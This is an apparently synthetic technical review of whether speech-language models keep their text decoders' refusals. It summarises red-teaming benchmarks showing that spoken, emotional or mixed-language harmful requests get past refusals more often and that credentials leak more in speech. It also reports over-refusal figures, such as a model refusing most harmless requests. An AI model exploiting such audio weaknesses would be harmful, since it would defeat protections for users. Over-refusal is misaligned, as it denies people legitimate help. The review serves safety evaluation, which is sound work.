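# Safety fine-tuning and external filters for speech-language models built on instruction-tuned text decoders

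## How a speech model is built on a text decoder, and where its safety can come from

A speech-language model is a language model that takes speech as input without relying on a separate transcript. A person asks a question aloud and the model writes an answer. Many developers build one by attaching a network that processes sound to an existing text language model, which already follows instructions and refuses harmful requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. The text model is called the text decoder because it writes the answer. A decoder is "instruction-tuned" if its developers trained it to follow requests.

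It isn't clear that the text decoder's refusals carry over to speech, so the developer has three options, which can be combined. The first is to rely on the refusals carrying over. The second is safety fine-tuning, further training that changes the model's weights so that it refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. The third leaves the weights unchanged and adds an external filter: a separate model or rule that checks the input, the output or both, and can block them. How the model processes a spoken question determines what each option can affect.

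### From waveform to answer

IBM's Granite Speech, a family of small open models for transcription and translation, is a convenient example because IBM has published the dimensions of most of its parts. A three-second question recorded at 16,000 samples a second is 48,000 numbers. *Granite-speech* (Saon, Dekel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that first measures the energy of the sound in 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds, which gives 100 vectors a second, or 300 for the question. The system then stacks neighbouring vectors in pairs, which leaves 50 a second, or 150 for the question.

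These go into the speech encoder, the network that turns a waveform into a sequence of vectors. Granite's encoder is a stack of conformer blocks, which combine attention (each position draws on others, here within the same four seconds of audio) with convolution (each position draws on its close neighbours). IBM trained it to transcribe speech character by character, so its output presumably carries mainly the wording. The encoder outputs as many vectors as it receives, in this case 150.

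The decoder can't use those vectors yet because it works on embeddings, the vectors that stand for written tokens (words or pieces of words), and the encoder's output is in a different format and too long. A small network called the projector shortens that output and maps it into vectors that the decoder can process. *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, gives two reasons for the shortening: a shorter sequence makes training and use simpler, and it helps if speech arrives at roughly the rate of text.

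Granite's projector is a windowed Q-Former. It cuts the encoder's output into windows of 15 vectors and applies three trained "query" vectors to each window. Every query produces a weighted average of what is in the window, and the weights depend on how well the query matches each vector there. In symbols, with Q for the queries, H for the window, d for the size of the vectors and the three W's for trained matrices:

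Attn(Q, H) = softmax(QW_Q (HW_K)ᵀ / √d) HW_V

Each group of 15 vectors becomes three, so the 150 vectors in the example become 30, or 10 per second. At an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute, or 2.5 words a second, the decoder receives about four vectors per word.

In the last step, the software replaces the audio placeholder in the written prompt with the 30 vectors, and the decoder processes the whole sequence and generates its output one token at a time. The decoder therefore receives a spoken question as a series of embeddings that differ from the written-word embeddings it would normally process.

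### What the developers train and what they freeze

Speech adaptation, also called modality adaptation, is the training that teaches the decoder to use the encoder's output. According to *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025), developers often "freeze" the encoder and decoder during this training, holding their weights fixed, and train only the projector between them. In *Language-Aware Distillation for Multilingual Instruction-Following Speech LLMs with ASR-Only Supervision* (2026), for example, the researchers joined a frozen encoder from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, to a frozen instruction-tuned decoder with eight billion parameters. They froze the decoder partly to keep it from losing its reasoning ability.

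*BLSP-KD* (2024) argues for changing the decoder too, because a projector is small and may not be able to bridge the gap between speech and text alone. The usual tool is a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights that the developer trains while the original weights stay fixed. The adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W in the decoder, giving W + BA. Saon and colleagues added adapters of rank 64 (the width of the thin matrices) to two of the matrices in every attention layer and trained them together with the projector. Microsoft took a similar approach with Phi-4-Multimodal, keeping the language model itself frozen so that its performance on text-only input would not change (*Phi-4-Mini Technical Report*, 2025).

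That guarantee holds only while the adapter is off. An ordinary LoRA adapter that is left on changes the decoder's behaviour on every input, whether text or speech. *BLSP-KD* proposes a version that acts only on the speech vectors and leaves text processing unchanged. IBM's Granite Speech 3.3 turns the adapter off whenever a prompt has no audio.

(IBM's documents disagree about the encoder. Saon and colleagues froze it while training the projector and adapters, whereas IBM's *Granite-speech-3.3-8b (revision 3.3.2)* (2025), the model's card, lists all three as trained jointly. The card also notes that the paper covers only the initial release, but the card for the earlier version 3.2 has the same wording, so a change of recipe may not explain the difference. For refusals it probably matters less than what happened to the decoder.)

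A frozen decoder keeps every weight that produced its refusals, but the design alone doesn't show whether 30 projected vectors will trigger a refusal the way the same words would in writing. An active LoRA adapter adds a second uncertainty because it slightly changes the decoder that learned to refuse. The adaptation data can also train the model to do something other than refuse. Granite's data paired recordings with transcripts or translations, so the correct output for a recording of someone saying something vile was a faithful transcript.

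### The pipeline that transcribes first

The alternative to this design is a cascade, in which a speech recognizer transcribes the audio and an ordinary text model receives the transcript. A cascade needs no projector or speech adaptation, and the text model gets the same kind of input its developers used to train its refusals. But the text model doesn't receive the speaker's tone of voice, and it can't recover what was said from a badly garbled transcript.

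In practice, the two designs can behave more alike than their diagrams suggest. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) compared speech-language models with cascades that used the same text decoder, so that differences in how the decoders reason would not affect the comparison. Let A be the audio, T its transcript and Y the right answer to some task. The surplus of the audio is I(A;Y) − I(T;Y), which is how much more information the audio carries about the answer than the transcript does. Billa predicted that when the surplus is close to zero, both systems should give the same answers and make the same mistakes.

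That prediction did well for Ultravox, a speech model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. When Ultravox sorted news stories into four topics, its agreement with the matching cascade was 0.93 on Cohen's κ, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When Ultravox and the cascade were both wrong, they picked the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio, a speech model from Alibaba, agreed less with its matching cascade, at 0.54 to 0.85 across the tasks where a transcript should be enough. When background chatter was as loud as the speaker, the stronger Whisper cascade lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points of accuracy, while the speech models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 on two of the three tasks.

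Billa's tasks were harmless, so this isn't evidence about refusals, but it does give a reason to expect that refusals carry over better in some models than in others. If a model treats speech much as it would treat a transcript, the decoder's earlier training is more likely to apply. For most harmful requests the surplus should be near zero, since a request for a bomb recipe is as dangerous typed as spoken. But a voice can also suggest that the speaker is a child or in distress, and a transcript loses that information.

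### Where refusals come from

A text model learns to refuse late in its training. Developers first train it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues a question in some plausible way, which may or may not be an answer. Developers then train it on instructions paired with good responses, which for harmful instructions are refusals. A further stage commonly uses preference data, in which one of two answers to the same request is marked as better, and trains the model to make the better answer more likely. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a fairly typical recipe for Microsoft's text model. Microsoft used published preference data on both helpfulness and harmlessness, added data it had generated for its own list of harms, and had the model red-teamed, meaning that testers looked for harmful requests it would still answer. The helpfulness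 data is included because a model trained only on refusals can learn to refuse far too much.

A speech-language model's refusal of a spoken request is inherited if it comes purely from this earlier training on text. Inherited refusals require no extra work from the developer, but their weakness is that the decoder learned them from written tokens.

The developer can also train the model to refuse harmful spoken requests by including such requests in its training examples. According to the *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report*, Microsoft trained Phi-4-Multimodal on audio safety data as well as tens of millions of speech examples for transcription, translation and question answering. This deals with the mismatch directly, but it requires assembling the recordings, running the training and checking that the model hasn't become worse at something else.

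An external filter doesn't depend on what the decoder has learned. A developer can add one to a finished model, even somebody else's, and replace it later without retraining anything. But the filter makes errors of its own and adds computation to each request it checks.

### What IBM chose for Granite Speech

Granite Speech shows how much can depend on which checkpoint the developer starts from. Version 3.3 starts from Granite 3.3 Instruct, an instruction-tuned decoder, and has two modes. If a prompt includes audio, the software turns on the encoder, the projector and the LoRA adapter. If it doesn't, all three stay off, and the model has exactly the same weights as Granite 3.3 Instruct. Soule and Bergmann explain in *IBM Granite 3.3*, the company's announcement, that answering a spoken question therefore takes two calls, one to transcribe the audio and another to send the transcribed text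 to the language model.

Saon and colleagues present the design as safer than models that learn from mixed speech and text tokens early in training. They argue that instruction and preference training is much more extensive for text than for audio, so an attack that fails in writing might succeed in speech. A text model that stays intact, or changes only by a small adapter, should keep more of its safety. This is hard to dispute for the second call, because version 3.3 answers questions by first transcribing the speech and then passing the transcript to the unmodified text model. The models used for the two steps share most of their weights.

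The evidence that the model stays safe in speech mode is weaker. Saon and colleagues took harmful written instructions from safety benchmarks and paired them first with faint noise and then with recordings of real speech. The model repeated each instruction word for word, then transcribed the speech if there was any. They conclude that the speech interface maintains the text model's strong refusal behaviour. That seems too generous, because the model repeated the instructions without refusing them, and the test included no spoken harmful requests. More likely, the adapter, which was trained only on transcripts and translations, had left the decoder doing little besides transcribing.

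IBM largely confirms this on the model card, where it describes echoing as the model's response to an unfamiliar prompt, counts that as a protection, and warns that more general speech tasks may be riskier. Echoing is a good protection for a model used for transcription, but it is no use to a developer who wants the model to answer a spoken question in one pass.

Later versions changed the decoder. Granite 4.0 1B Speech, from March 2026, already used a base model, according to Codesota's *Granite 4.0 1B Speech*, a third-party copy of IBM's card. For version 4.1, released that April, the decoder is an intermediate checkpoint of granite-4.0-1b-base, according to IBM's own *Granite-Speech-4.1-2B* card. This is apparently a snapshot from partway through the base model's training, which IBM then fine-tuned on its speech data. IBM also makes instruction-tuned models of this size, including *Granite-4.0-H-1B*,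 a close relative fine-tuned from its own base model, but the speech models skip instruction tuning.

A base decoder should have few refusals to pass on, because refusal training comes afterwards. It may still decline occasionally, imitating people who decline to help in ordinary web text. 4.1 also seems to have no unmodified instruct model that developers can use by turning off the adapter. IBM's sample code for 3.3 loads the adapter for audio and leaves it off for text, but the sample code for 4.1 has no such step. zeromodels' *granite_speech_4_1_2b_plus*, a third-party conversion of one 4.1 variant, describes the adapter as fully merged into the decoder. A developer who wants to build a voice assistant on 4.1 therefore has to either send the transcript to another text model and rely on that model's refusals, or train 4.1 both to answer questions and to refuse.

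Through all these changes, IBM has kept recommending an external filter, Granite Guardian, which is a separate model that flags risks in prompts and responses. IBM gave this advice in its *Granite-speech-3.2-8b* (2025) card and repeated it for 3.3, 4.0 and 4.1. In its *Granite 4.0 1B Speech* (2026) post, it aimed the advice at production deployments that need additional risk detection. Guardian supplements the instruct model's own refusals in 3.3, but in 4.1 there may be little other protection besides the model's tendency to transcribe whatever it gets.

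### Two numbers for comparing the options

The harmful-answer rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Papers also call it the attack success rate, the jailbreak success rate or the unsafe rate. Each paper uses its own judge to decide what counts as harmful, so rates from different papers are rarely directly comparable. The over-refusal rate, also called the over-rejection rate, is the share of harmless requests that the system refuses.

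Suppose a developer plays 200 harmful and 200 harmless spoken requests to three systems, with these invented results:

| System | Harmful answers | Harmful-answer rate | Harmless requests refused | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 30 of 200 | 15% | 10 of 200 | 5% |
| Model with a filter | 6 of 200 | 3% | 26 of 200 | 13% |
| Model that refuses everything | 0 of 200 | 0% | 200 of 200 | 100% |

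The filter stopped 24 of the 30 harmful answers, but it also blocked 16 harmless requests that the model would have answered. The table can't show whether that's a good trade, because that depends on how bad the harmful answers were and how much users mind having harmless requests blocked. The table includes the last row because a developer who looks only at the harmful-answer rate would have to pick that system.

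A speech model can also fail to answer a harmful request without refusing it, so subtracting the refusal rate from 100% doesn't give the harmful-answer rate. Of the 200 harmful requests, the model alone might refuse 150, answer 30 harmfully, and mishear or merely transcribe the other 20. Those 20 count as safe. If the developer later improves the model's hearing, they could become refusals or harmful answers, and the test doesn't show which. Granite's echoes belong in the same group because they are neither harmful answers nor refusals.

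## Testing whether the decoder's refusals carry over to speech

The harmful-answer rate for spoken requests can't show by itself whether the decoder's refusals carried over. A rate of 15% might mean that speech gets around refusals that work well in writing, or that the decoder never refused much in the first place. To tell these apart, a developer can put the same harmful questions to the text decoder alone, then to the finished speech model in writing, and then to the speech model as recordings. If H is the harmful-answer rate in each case,

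H(speech model, audio) − H(decoder, text) = [H(speech model, text) − H(decoder, text)] + [H(speech model, audio) − H(speech model, text)]

The first bracket measures damage from speech adaptation that appears even when the question is typed. If it is large, the training has made the decoder refuse less in general. The second bracket measures weakness specific to audio. If only the second is large, the decoder can still refuse, but spoken questions trigger refusals less reliably than written ones.

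The subtraction works only if everything else stays the same, including the judge (usually another language model that labels the answers) and any written instruction that accompanies the question. The decoder in the first step should also be the exact checkpoint that the speech model started from. Otherwise the first bracket also includes the effect of any differences between the two checkpoints.

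The first bracket is always zero in some designs, such as Granite Speech 3.3, whose adapter is off for written questions. Any harm the adapter does then appears in the second bracket and looks like a problem with audio. A developer who can control the adapter should run the written questions again with it on.

### The test on Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio

In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2024) ran all three steps on two speech models from Alibaba. They took 350 harmful questions in seven categories, turned them into speech with Google's synthetic voice, and asked each question five times. They used the model Llama Guard 3 to classify the answers as safe or unsafe. For the first step they used Qwen-7B-Chat, which they identify as the decoder of both speech models.

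Each recording came with a written instruction to generate detailed steps for the question in the audio. When the researchers put nearly the same wording around the written questions, the decoder's harmful-answer rate rose from 2.2% to 7.1% with no audio involved. A developer who compared bare written questions with spoken ones that carried the instruction would have blamed speech for that increase. With the instruction present throughout, the rates were:

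| Speech model | Decoder, text | Speech model, text | Speech model, audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 7.1% | 19.5% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 7.1% | 10.9% | 28.1% |

After adaptation to audio, Qwen-Audio failed to refuse written questions about 12 points more often than its original text decoder did, and speaking the questions added another 37 points. For Qwen2-Audio, the increases were 4 and 17 points. In both models, most of the increase appeared only when the questions were spoken.

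These rates are shares of all attempts. Yang and colleagues also measured the share of questions that drew at least one harmful answer in five attempts, which was 57% for Qwen2-Audio. This measure may be closer to the practical risk, because a user who gets a refusal can ask again. The paper's best-known figure, an average of 69% for four open models, uses the same measure.

The 69% is a poor measure of how refusals carry over, because two of the four models, the two sizes of SALMONN, use a decoder that gave few refusals to begin with. That decoder, Vicuna, had no safety training and gave harmful answers in about 62% of attempts when the questions were written. The smaller SALMONN gave harmful answers in 52% of attempts when the questions were spoken, but Yang and colleagues attribute SALMONN's lower scores to its many irrelevant answers.

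### Misheard questions

Misheard questions can make a model look safer than it is. *SpeechGuard* (Peri, Jayanthi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the speaker asks how to launder money and the model talks about lending money.

One test used SpeechGPT, an early speech model. Fifteen American speakers read 180 harmful questions aloud, which gave 360 recordings at two sampling rates. Claude 2.1 then labelled each answer for safety and for relevance to the question. The share of answers that were both safe and relevant fell from 53.3% for written questions to 43.9% for spoken ones. When irrelevant answers were also counted, the share that were safe rose from 53.3% to 61.3%.

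Subtracting the published totals from one another gives all four outcomes:

| Answer | Written questions | Spoken questions |
|---|---|---|
| Safe and relevant | 53.3% | 43.9% |
| Safe but irrelevant | 0% | 17.4% |
| Unsafe and relevant | 44.5% | 30.0% |
| Unsafe but irrelevant | 2.2% | 8.7% |

The safe-and-relevant measure removes the credit for mishearing, but it has a problem of its own. It falls whenever a model understands fewer questions, even if the model refuses just as often when it does understand. To isolate refusals, the developer should look only at the questions that received a relevant answer. Of those, SpeechGPT answered 54% safely in writing and 59% safely in speech. So these results don't show that its refusals were weaker in speech. They show that about a quarter of the spoken questions got an answer to something else. (Even this comparison is imperfect, because the questions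 that a model understands may also be the ones it finds easiest to refuse.)

In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) checked whether the model understood each request and calculated all other scores only on the requests it understood. They put 1,400 harmful requests to Qwen2-Audio and Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal in a single synthetic voice, and sorted the answers into refusals, harmless answers, risky answers with a warning, and plainly harmful answers. They counted the last two as harmful.

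Phi-4-Multimodal refused about 50% of the requests it understood and answered 10% harmfully, while Qwen2-Audio refused 46% and answered 11% harmfully. Most of the remaining answers were harmless but not refusals. On controversial topics, for instance, Phi-4-Multimodal refused 10% of requests and gave harmful answers to 1%, so counting every non-refusal as a failure would greatly overstate how often it answered harmfully.

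Aloufi and colleagues also calculated that safety declined between text and audio by about 31% for Qwen2-Audio and 22% for Phi-4-Multimodal, in relative terms. The second figure is more worrying because Microsoft had trained Phi-4-Multimodal on audio safety data and wasn't relying only on refusals inherited from the text decoder.

### Plain harmful requests to newer models

More recent evidence is more encouraging for developers who hope to rely on the decoder's refusals. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models and variants in English and Chinese, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni, OpenAI's GPT-4o-Audio and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. One part of the benchmark presents openly harmful requests as text, as clean speech, and as speech with varied speakers and background sounds.

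Every open model and GPT-4o-Audio had refusal rates above 91% when there was no attempt to trick them. Moving from text to speech made little difference, though Gemini 3 Pro refused more often in speech, at 92.1% on clean audio compared with 82.5% on English text. These results differ greatly from the 2024 results for Qwen-Audio.

Two features of the study limit what a developer can conclude from it. Wang and colleagues discarded any synthetic recording in which a speech recognizer got more than 5% of the words wrong, so the results apply only to speech that is easy to understand. This removed 9.2% of the African English clips and 6.8% of the Indian English ones, compared with 1.4% to 5.3% for the varieties of Chinese. The study also didn't test the decoders on their own, and Wang and colleagues note that the companies don't publish what their safety training data contains. The models may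 refuse spoken requests because the decoders' refusals carried over, or because their developers trained them on spoken requests too.

A decoder could also pass on safeguards other than refusing harmful requests. Wang and colleagues tested whether models would repeat, format or save credentials such as account numbers and API keys. Gemini 3 Pro's refusals hold up well in speech, but its protection of credentials largely disappears. It leaked them in 24% of written cases and 78% of cases in clean speech. Qwen3-Omni had little protection to lose, since it leaked them in 73% of written cases and 70% of cases in clean speech.

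A developer also cannot predict the result from which decoder a model uses. Foo and Lee (2026) mainly studied the internal causes of refusal in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*, but they first measured how often each speech model refused harmful spoken requests. Qwen2.5-Omni refused all of them, while Audio Flamingo 3, which has the same Qwen2.5-7B decoder, refused 68%. Ultravox and DeSTA2.5-Audio, which both use Llama 3.1, refused 83% and 87%. Foo and Lee dropped another model, LLaMA-Omni, because it refused so rarely. The samples were probably small, but the 32-point gap between the two models with the same Qwen decoder is too large to ignore, and something in the adaptation must account for much of it.

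Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026), in *SpeechJBB*, found an even wider spread among nine models. They translated 100 harmful requests into four other European languages and had a synthesizer speak them all. When each request was in a single language, the harmful-answer rate ranged from 2.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 46.8% for Voxtral, an open model from Mistral. Voxtral solved 73% of a set of spoken maths problems, so its safety failures don't come from poor comprehension. When the requests mixed two languages, most models refused less often, especially if neither language was English.

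SpeechJBB doesn't test the requests in writing either, so it can't show whether Voxtral lost its refusals in speech or had few to begin with. But it does include harmless requests, which change how some of the scores should be read. SALMONN refused 72% of the harmful single-language requests but also 62% of the harmless ones, so it was apparently refusing almost regardless of content. Audio Flamingo 3 refused 66% of the harmful requests and 35% of the harmless ones, so it did distinguish between them.

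Every version of the test therefore needs harmless questions alongside the harmful ones, preferably on the same topics. According to *AOR-Bench* (2026), audio lacked a dedicated benchmark for over-refusal, and researchers had been measuring it with text datasets converted to speech. Its test items combine speech that sounds harmful with background audio that makes it innocent. An example might be a shouted threat over the noise of a video game. A model that attends only to the words will refuse, and a test derived only from text would count that refusal as correct.

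### The speaker's emotion

Most of these tests use a calm voice. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also tested emotional speech, using 520 requests from AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful instructions. A synthesizer spoke each request in a neutral voice and in five emotions at three intensities, with the speaker's other characteristics held fixed. The researchers kept a recording only if at least three annotators agreed on its emotion. They then tested ten models on the speech and on the original text, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer followed the request and gave harmful information.

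The harmful-answer rates for five of the ten models show how much the pattern varies:

| Model | Written | Spoken, average | Lowest emotion | Highest emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.0% | 0.2% | 0.1% (angry) | 0.4% (sad) |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0.4% (neutral, angry) | 1.0% (fearful) |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 1.2% | 4.9% | 3.1% (sad) | 8.0% (angry) |
| SALMONN 7B | 23.7% | 28.1% | 21.7% (fearful) | 34.2% (neutral) |
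| SALMONN 13B | 48.5% | 73.6% | 70.8% (angry) | 81.0% (disgusted) |

The speaker's emotion made a large difference to some models and hardly any to others. No single emotion was the most dangerous for every model, and for SALMONN 7B the neutral voice was the worst. MiniCPM-o's results should concern a developer most. Its rate was 3.3% in a neutral voice, which looks fairly safe, but 16.9% when the speaker sounded very angry, so a developer who tested only a calm voice would have missed the increase.

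Feng and colleagues also conclude that medium intensity is often riskier than high intensity, which seems too strong. They compared intensities only for each model's worst emotion, and harmful answers were most frequent at medium intensity for five of the ten models. DeSTA2.5-Audio gave seven harmful answers out of 520 at medium intensity and three at high.

Six of the ten models gave more harmful answers in speech than in writing, and four gave fewer. Fewer harmful answers don't necessarily mean more refusals, because a model that mishears a request can give an answer that counts as safe. Feng and colleagues therefore provide a useful check by separately counting how often the models produced a typical refusal phrase. Qwen2-Audio's harmful-answer rate was slightly lower in speech (1.8% against 2.3%), yet the share of its answers without a refusal phrase rose from 1% to 5%, so it was refusing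 less and presumably misunderstanding more. Qwen2.5-Omni refused more often in speech and also gave fewer harmful answers, so its improvement looks real.

DeSTA2.5-Audio comes closest in this group to a test of pure inheritance. Foo and Lee report that its developers kept the decoder frozen, so its result on written requests should be the decoder's own. It refused written and spoken requests about equally often. However, the decoder receives a speech recognizer's transcript along with the projected audio, which makes DeSTA2.5-Audio partly a cascade. Its results therefore support giving the decoder a transcript at least as much as they support relying on projected speech vectors.

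### When the words are harmless

The requests discussed so far are dangerous because of what they say. But a question about how to use a power drill might need a different answer if the speaker is a child.

Wang and colleagues built the second half of VoxSafeBench around cases like this, keeping the words the same and changing only the voice or the background. In one case, someone with slurred speech asks how to start a car and drive away immediately. In another, an adult asks about violent films while a child can be heard in the room. A text model and a human reviewer checked that every transcript was harmless on its own. The researchers also gave the speech models a general reminder that the right answer might depend on the speaker, the delivery or the background, without telling them which cue to look for.

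The models did badly even with the reminder. An answer counted as appropriate if it mentioned the cue and then either warned the speaker or declined. Gemini 3 Pro responded appropriately to 76% of the slurred requests but only 40% of those made in a child's voice. GPT-4o-Audio directly answered every request made in a child's voice.

A model could fail here because it doesn't detect the cue, detects it but doesn't use it, or wouldn't know what to do even if someone described the situation. To tell these apart, Wang and colleagues asked the model directly about the cue (for example, whether the voice belonged to a child or an adult) and also tested it with the cue written into the request.

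| Model and cue | Identifies cue when asked | Appropriate answer from audio | Appropriate answer with cue in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, child's voice | 83% | 40% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, slurred speech | 93% | 76% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, angry voice | 64% | 16% | 32% |
| Qwen3-Omni with reasoning, child's voice | 92% | 19% | 58% |

Wang and colleagues call the pattern in the first row a speech grounding gap. Gemini 3 Pro can usually identify the speaker as a child, and it usually answers appropriately if the request states this in words, but it often fails to take this into account when only the voice conveys it. The gap is wider for the standard version of Qwen3-Omni, which identified the child's voice 90% of the time but acted on it 0.5% of the time.

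The gap doesn't explain every failure. Gemini 3 Pro handled angry speakers poorly even when the anger was in writing, so it apparently hadn't learned to calm the situation before explaining how to use a dangerous tool. Kimi-Audio identified a child's voice in only 1.3% of cases, which suggests a failure of perception.

The scoring is strict, giving no credit to careful instructions that never mention the child. Some of the expected answers are also debatable, since people could reasonably disagree about whether a child who asks how to change a light bulb needs to be sent to an adult. But these problems are unlikely to explain the size of the gap, because Gemini 3 Pro answered the children directly in about 60% of cases.

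Refusals inherited from the text decoder are unlikely to solve this problem, because these requests are harmless in writing. Transcribing the speech first wouldn't help, because it would remove the audio cue that makes the harm detectable.

### Why the studies disagree

Three of these studies tested Qwen2-Audio on spoken requests. Yang and colleagues found a harmful-answer rate of 28%, Aloufi and colleagues found 11% (counting only the requests the model understood), and Feng and colleagues found 2%. These results place the same model among both the more dangerous and the safer systems, so most of the difference must come from the tests.

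The accompanying instruction is a likely cause, because Yang and colleagues asked for detailed steps, and that wording alone had tripled the rate for the text decoder. They also sampled answers with some randomness, whereas Feng and colleagues always took the model's most probable token. The questions differed too, and AdvBench has been public for years, so developers may well have trained their models to refuse requests like those in it.

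The measured failure rate can depend as much on the judge as on the model. When Feng and colleagues looked only for refusal phrases, SALMONN 7B's failure rate rose from 20% in writing to 87% in speech. When they used GPT-4o to check the same answers for harmful content, the rate rose from 24% to 28%. Counting refusal phrases can also understate failures. Only 9% of SpeechGPT's answers to written requests lacked a refusal phrase, but GPT-4o judged 19% harmful, so at least 10% of the answers contained a refusal phrase and were still judged harmful.

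Judges based on language models also have weaknesses, but researchers have checked some of them against people. Ceccatelli and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with two human annotators on 180 answers. GPT-4.1 agreed with the annotators 85% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 87% of the time. GPT-4.1 almost never confused a refusal with a harmful answer. Most of the disagreement was over whether an answer was harmful or just beside the point. That distinction matters for speech because a model that mishears a question may give an irrelevant answer, so a developer should read a sample of the non-refusals by hand.

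Synthetic voices are probably a smaller problem than they seem. Wang and colleagues reran the tests for several of their cues with recordings of three adults reading the scripts. The averages on the safety and privacy measures moved by no more than 3.2 points, and the ranking of the models stayed nearly the same. But they didn't do this for children's voices, slurred speech, accents or the openly harmful requests, so there is still no evidence that synthetic speech is an adequate substitute in those cases.

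The models themselves also differ, and some decoders have far more refusal behavior to pass on than others. On SpeechGuard's written questions, Llama-2-13B answered 75% safely and Mistral-7B only 4%. Newer speech models tend to have better-trained decoders, but they also differ from older ones in how they were adapted and perhaps in how much spoken safety data their developers used. The published results don't separate these factors, so the improvement since 2024 doesn't show that refusals now carry over without any help.

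### What a developer may assume about a new model

If the decoder refuses reliably in writing, a well-trained speech model built on it will probably refuse most plain harmful requests in clear English speech. This expectation is based on finished products, mostly from large companies. There is much less reason to expect the same of a model whose developer has just joined an encoder to a decoder and trained the result on transcripts, because none of the recent benchmarks tests such a model in all three steps.

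The easiest first test is to give the decoder alone a set of written questions. If it gives many harmful answers, the speech model has little safe behavior to inherit, and the developer can go straight to safety fine-tuning or a filter. If the decoder does well, the developer can compare its answers with the speech model's, question by question, because two models can have the same overall rate of harmful answers while failing on different requests. When the speech model gives a harmful or off-topic answer, asking it to transcribe the recording shows whether it understood the request.

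The number of questions limits what a good result can establish. If a model gives no harmful answers to 350 independent questions, the true rate for questions of that kind could still be nearly 0.9%, the 95% upper limit under the standard approximation of three divided by the number of trials. At that rate, a service that receives 10,000 such requests a day could give up to about 90 harmful answers daily. The limit also applies only to the voices and languages tested. An excellent score on questions asked in a calm American voice is weak evidence of how the model will respond to an angry speaker, a strong accent or a request in Italian, so the developer should test whatever kinds of speech users will produce.

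When the risk comes from the speaker or the surroundings, it is safer to assume the model will fail until a test shows otherwise. Such failures are probably acceptable in a transcription tool but not in an assistant for family homes, which will need training data or a filter that accounts for the voice as well as the words.

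## Finding out why refusals weaken

The tests so far can show that a speech model refuses harmful spoken requests less often than written ones, but not why. There are three likely causes. The decoder may fail to detect the harm when a request arrives as audio, it may detect the harm and answer anyway, or audio training may have changed the weights that produce refusals. Changed weights could also cause either of the first two problems, so a developer may find more than one cause in the same model.

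The right repair depends on why refusals weakened. A decoder that can't recognise harmful spoken requests needs examples of them, whereas one that recognises harm but doesn't refuse may need only a small adjustment. If training weakened the refusals, the developer can change the training. Each cause should produce a different pattern in the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next.

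| Possible cause | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|
| The decoder doesn't recognise the harm | Activations for harmful and harmless requests look alike in speech but differ clearly in writing |
| The decoder recognises the harm but doesn't refuse | The activations differ in speech too, but the signal that normally precedes a refusal stays weak |
| Training changed the weights that produce refusals | For the same recordings, the refusal signal was strong before training and weak afterwards, and undoing the weight change restores it |

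These checks require access to the model's weights. A developer who uses a model through a company's interface can test only its answers.

### The refusal direction

The signal in the table has a standard definition. Each layer of the decoder produces a vector, called a hidden state, for every position in the input. The one at the last position matters most here because the model uses it to choose the first word of its answer. Researchers take the average hidden state over requests that the model refused and subtract the average over requests that it answered. With h(x) for the hidden state of request x at a given layer,

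r = mean of h(x) over refused requests − mean of h(x) over answered requests

The vector r is the refusal direction at that layer. To see how strongly a new request activates it, researchers calculate the projection

p(x) = h(x) · r / ‖r‖

Suppose that hidden states had only two numbers, with an average of (9, 2) for refused requests and (1, 2) for answered ones. Then r is (8, 0), and a recorded request with the hidden state (7, 5) has a projection of 7 onto r, close to the refused group's average of 9. If the same recording gives (2, 5) after further training, its projection has fallen to 2, close to the answered group's average of 1.

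A low projection doesn't show whether the model detected the harm. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that three text models encode harmfulness and refusal at different positions. At the last word of the user's request, hidden states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the formatting markers that follow the request, they grouped by whether the model refused.

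To check that the two directions were separate, Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether harmless requests could cause harm, and had them answer "Certainly" or "No". Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the answers to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the answers at "No". A model can therefore represent a request as harmful without refusing it, at least in text.

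Some researchers instead calculate r by subtracting the average for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. This version can mix recognition with refusal, so a developer should check how each paper calculates r before comparing results across papers.

### Evidence that the decoder recognises spoken harm

Most of the evidence suggests that models still recognize harmful requests in plain speech. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict*, calculated the harmful-minus-harmless direction in Qwen2.5-Omni from written requests and again from the same requests as audio. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.974 (1 means they point the same way), and their lengths differed by less than 1%. The decoder therefore separated harmful from harmless requests almost exactly the same way in speech as in text.

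The separation was weaker when a request combined different forms, such as text with an image. The vectors for these combinations were 45% to 72% as long as the one for text, and refusals fell from about 97% to below 80%. A developer whose product combines recordings with written instructions should therefore test the combination as well as the recording alone.

Vectors can be similar without the decoder using them. Foo and Lee tested whether it does by removing the harmful-minus-harmless direction from one layer at a time and measuring the refusal margin, which compares how strongly the model favours opening with words like "I'm sorry" over words like "Sure". Qwen2.5-Omni's margin averaged 6.85 on harmful spoken requests. Removing the direction at layer 16 of 28 lowered it by 7.10, to just below zero, while removing the corresponding direction at the projector lowered it by 0.013.

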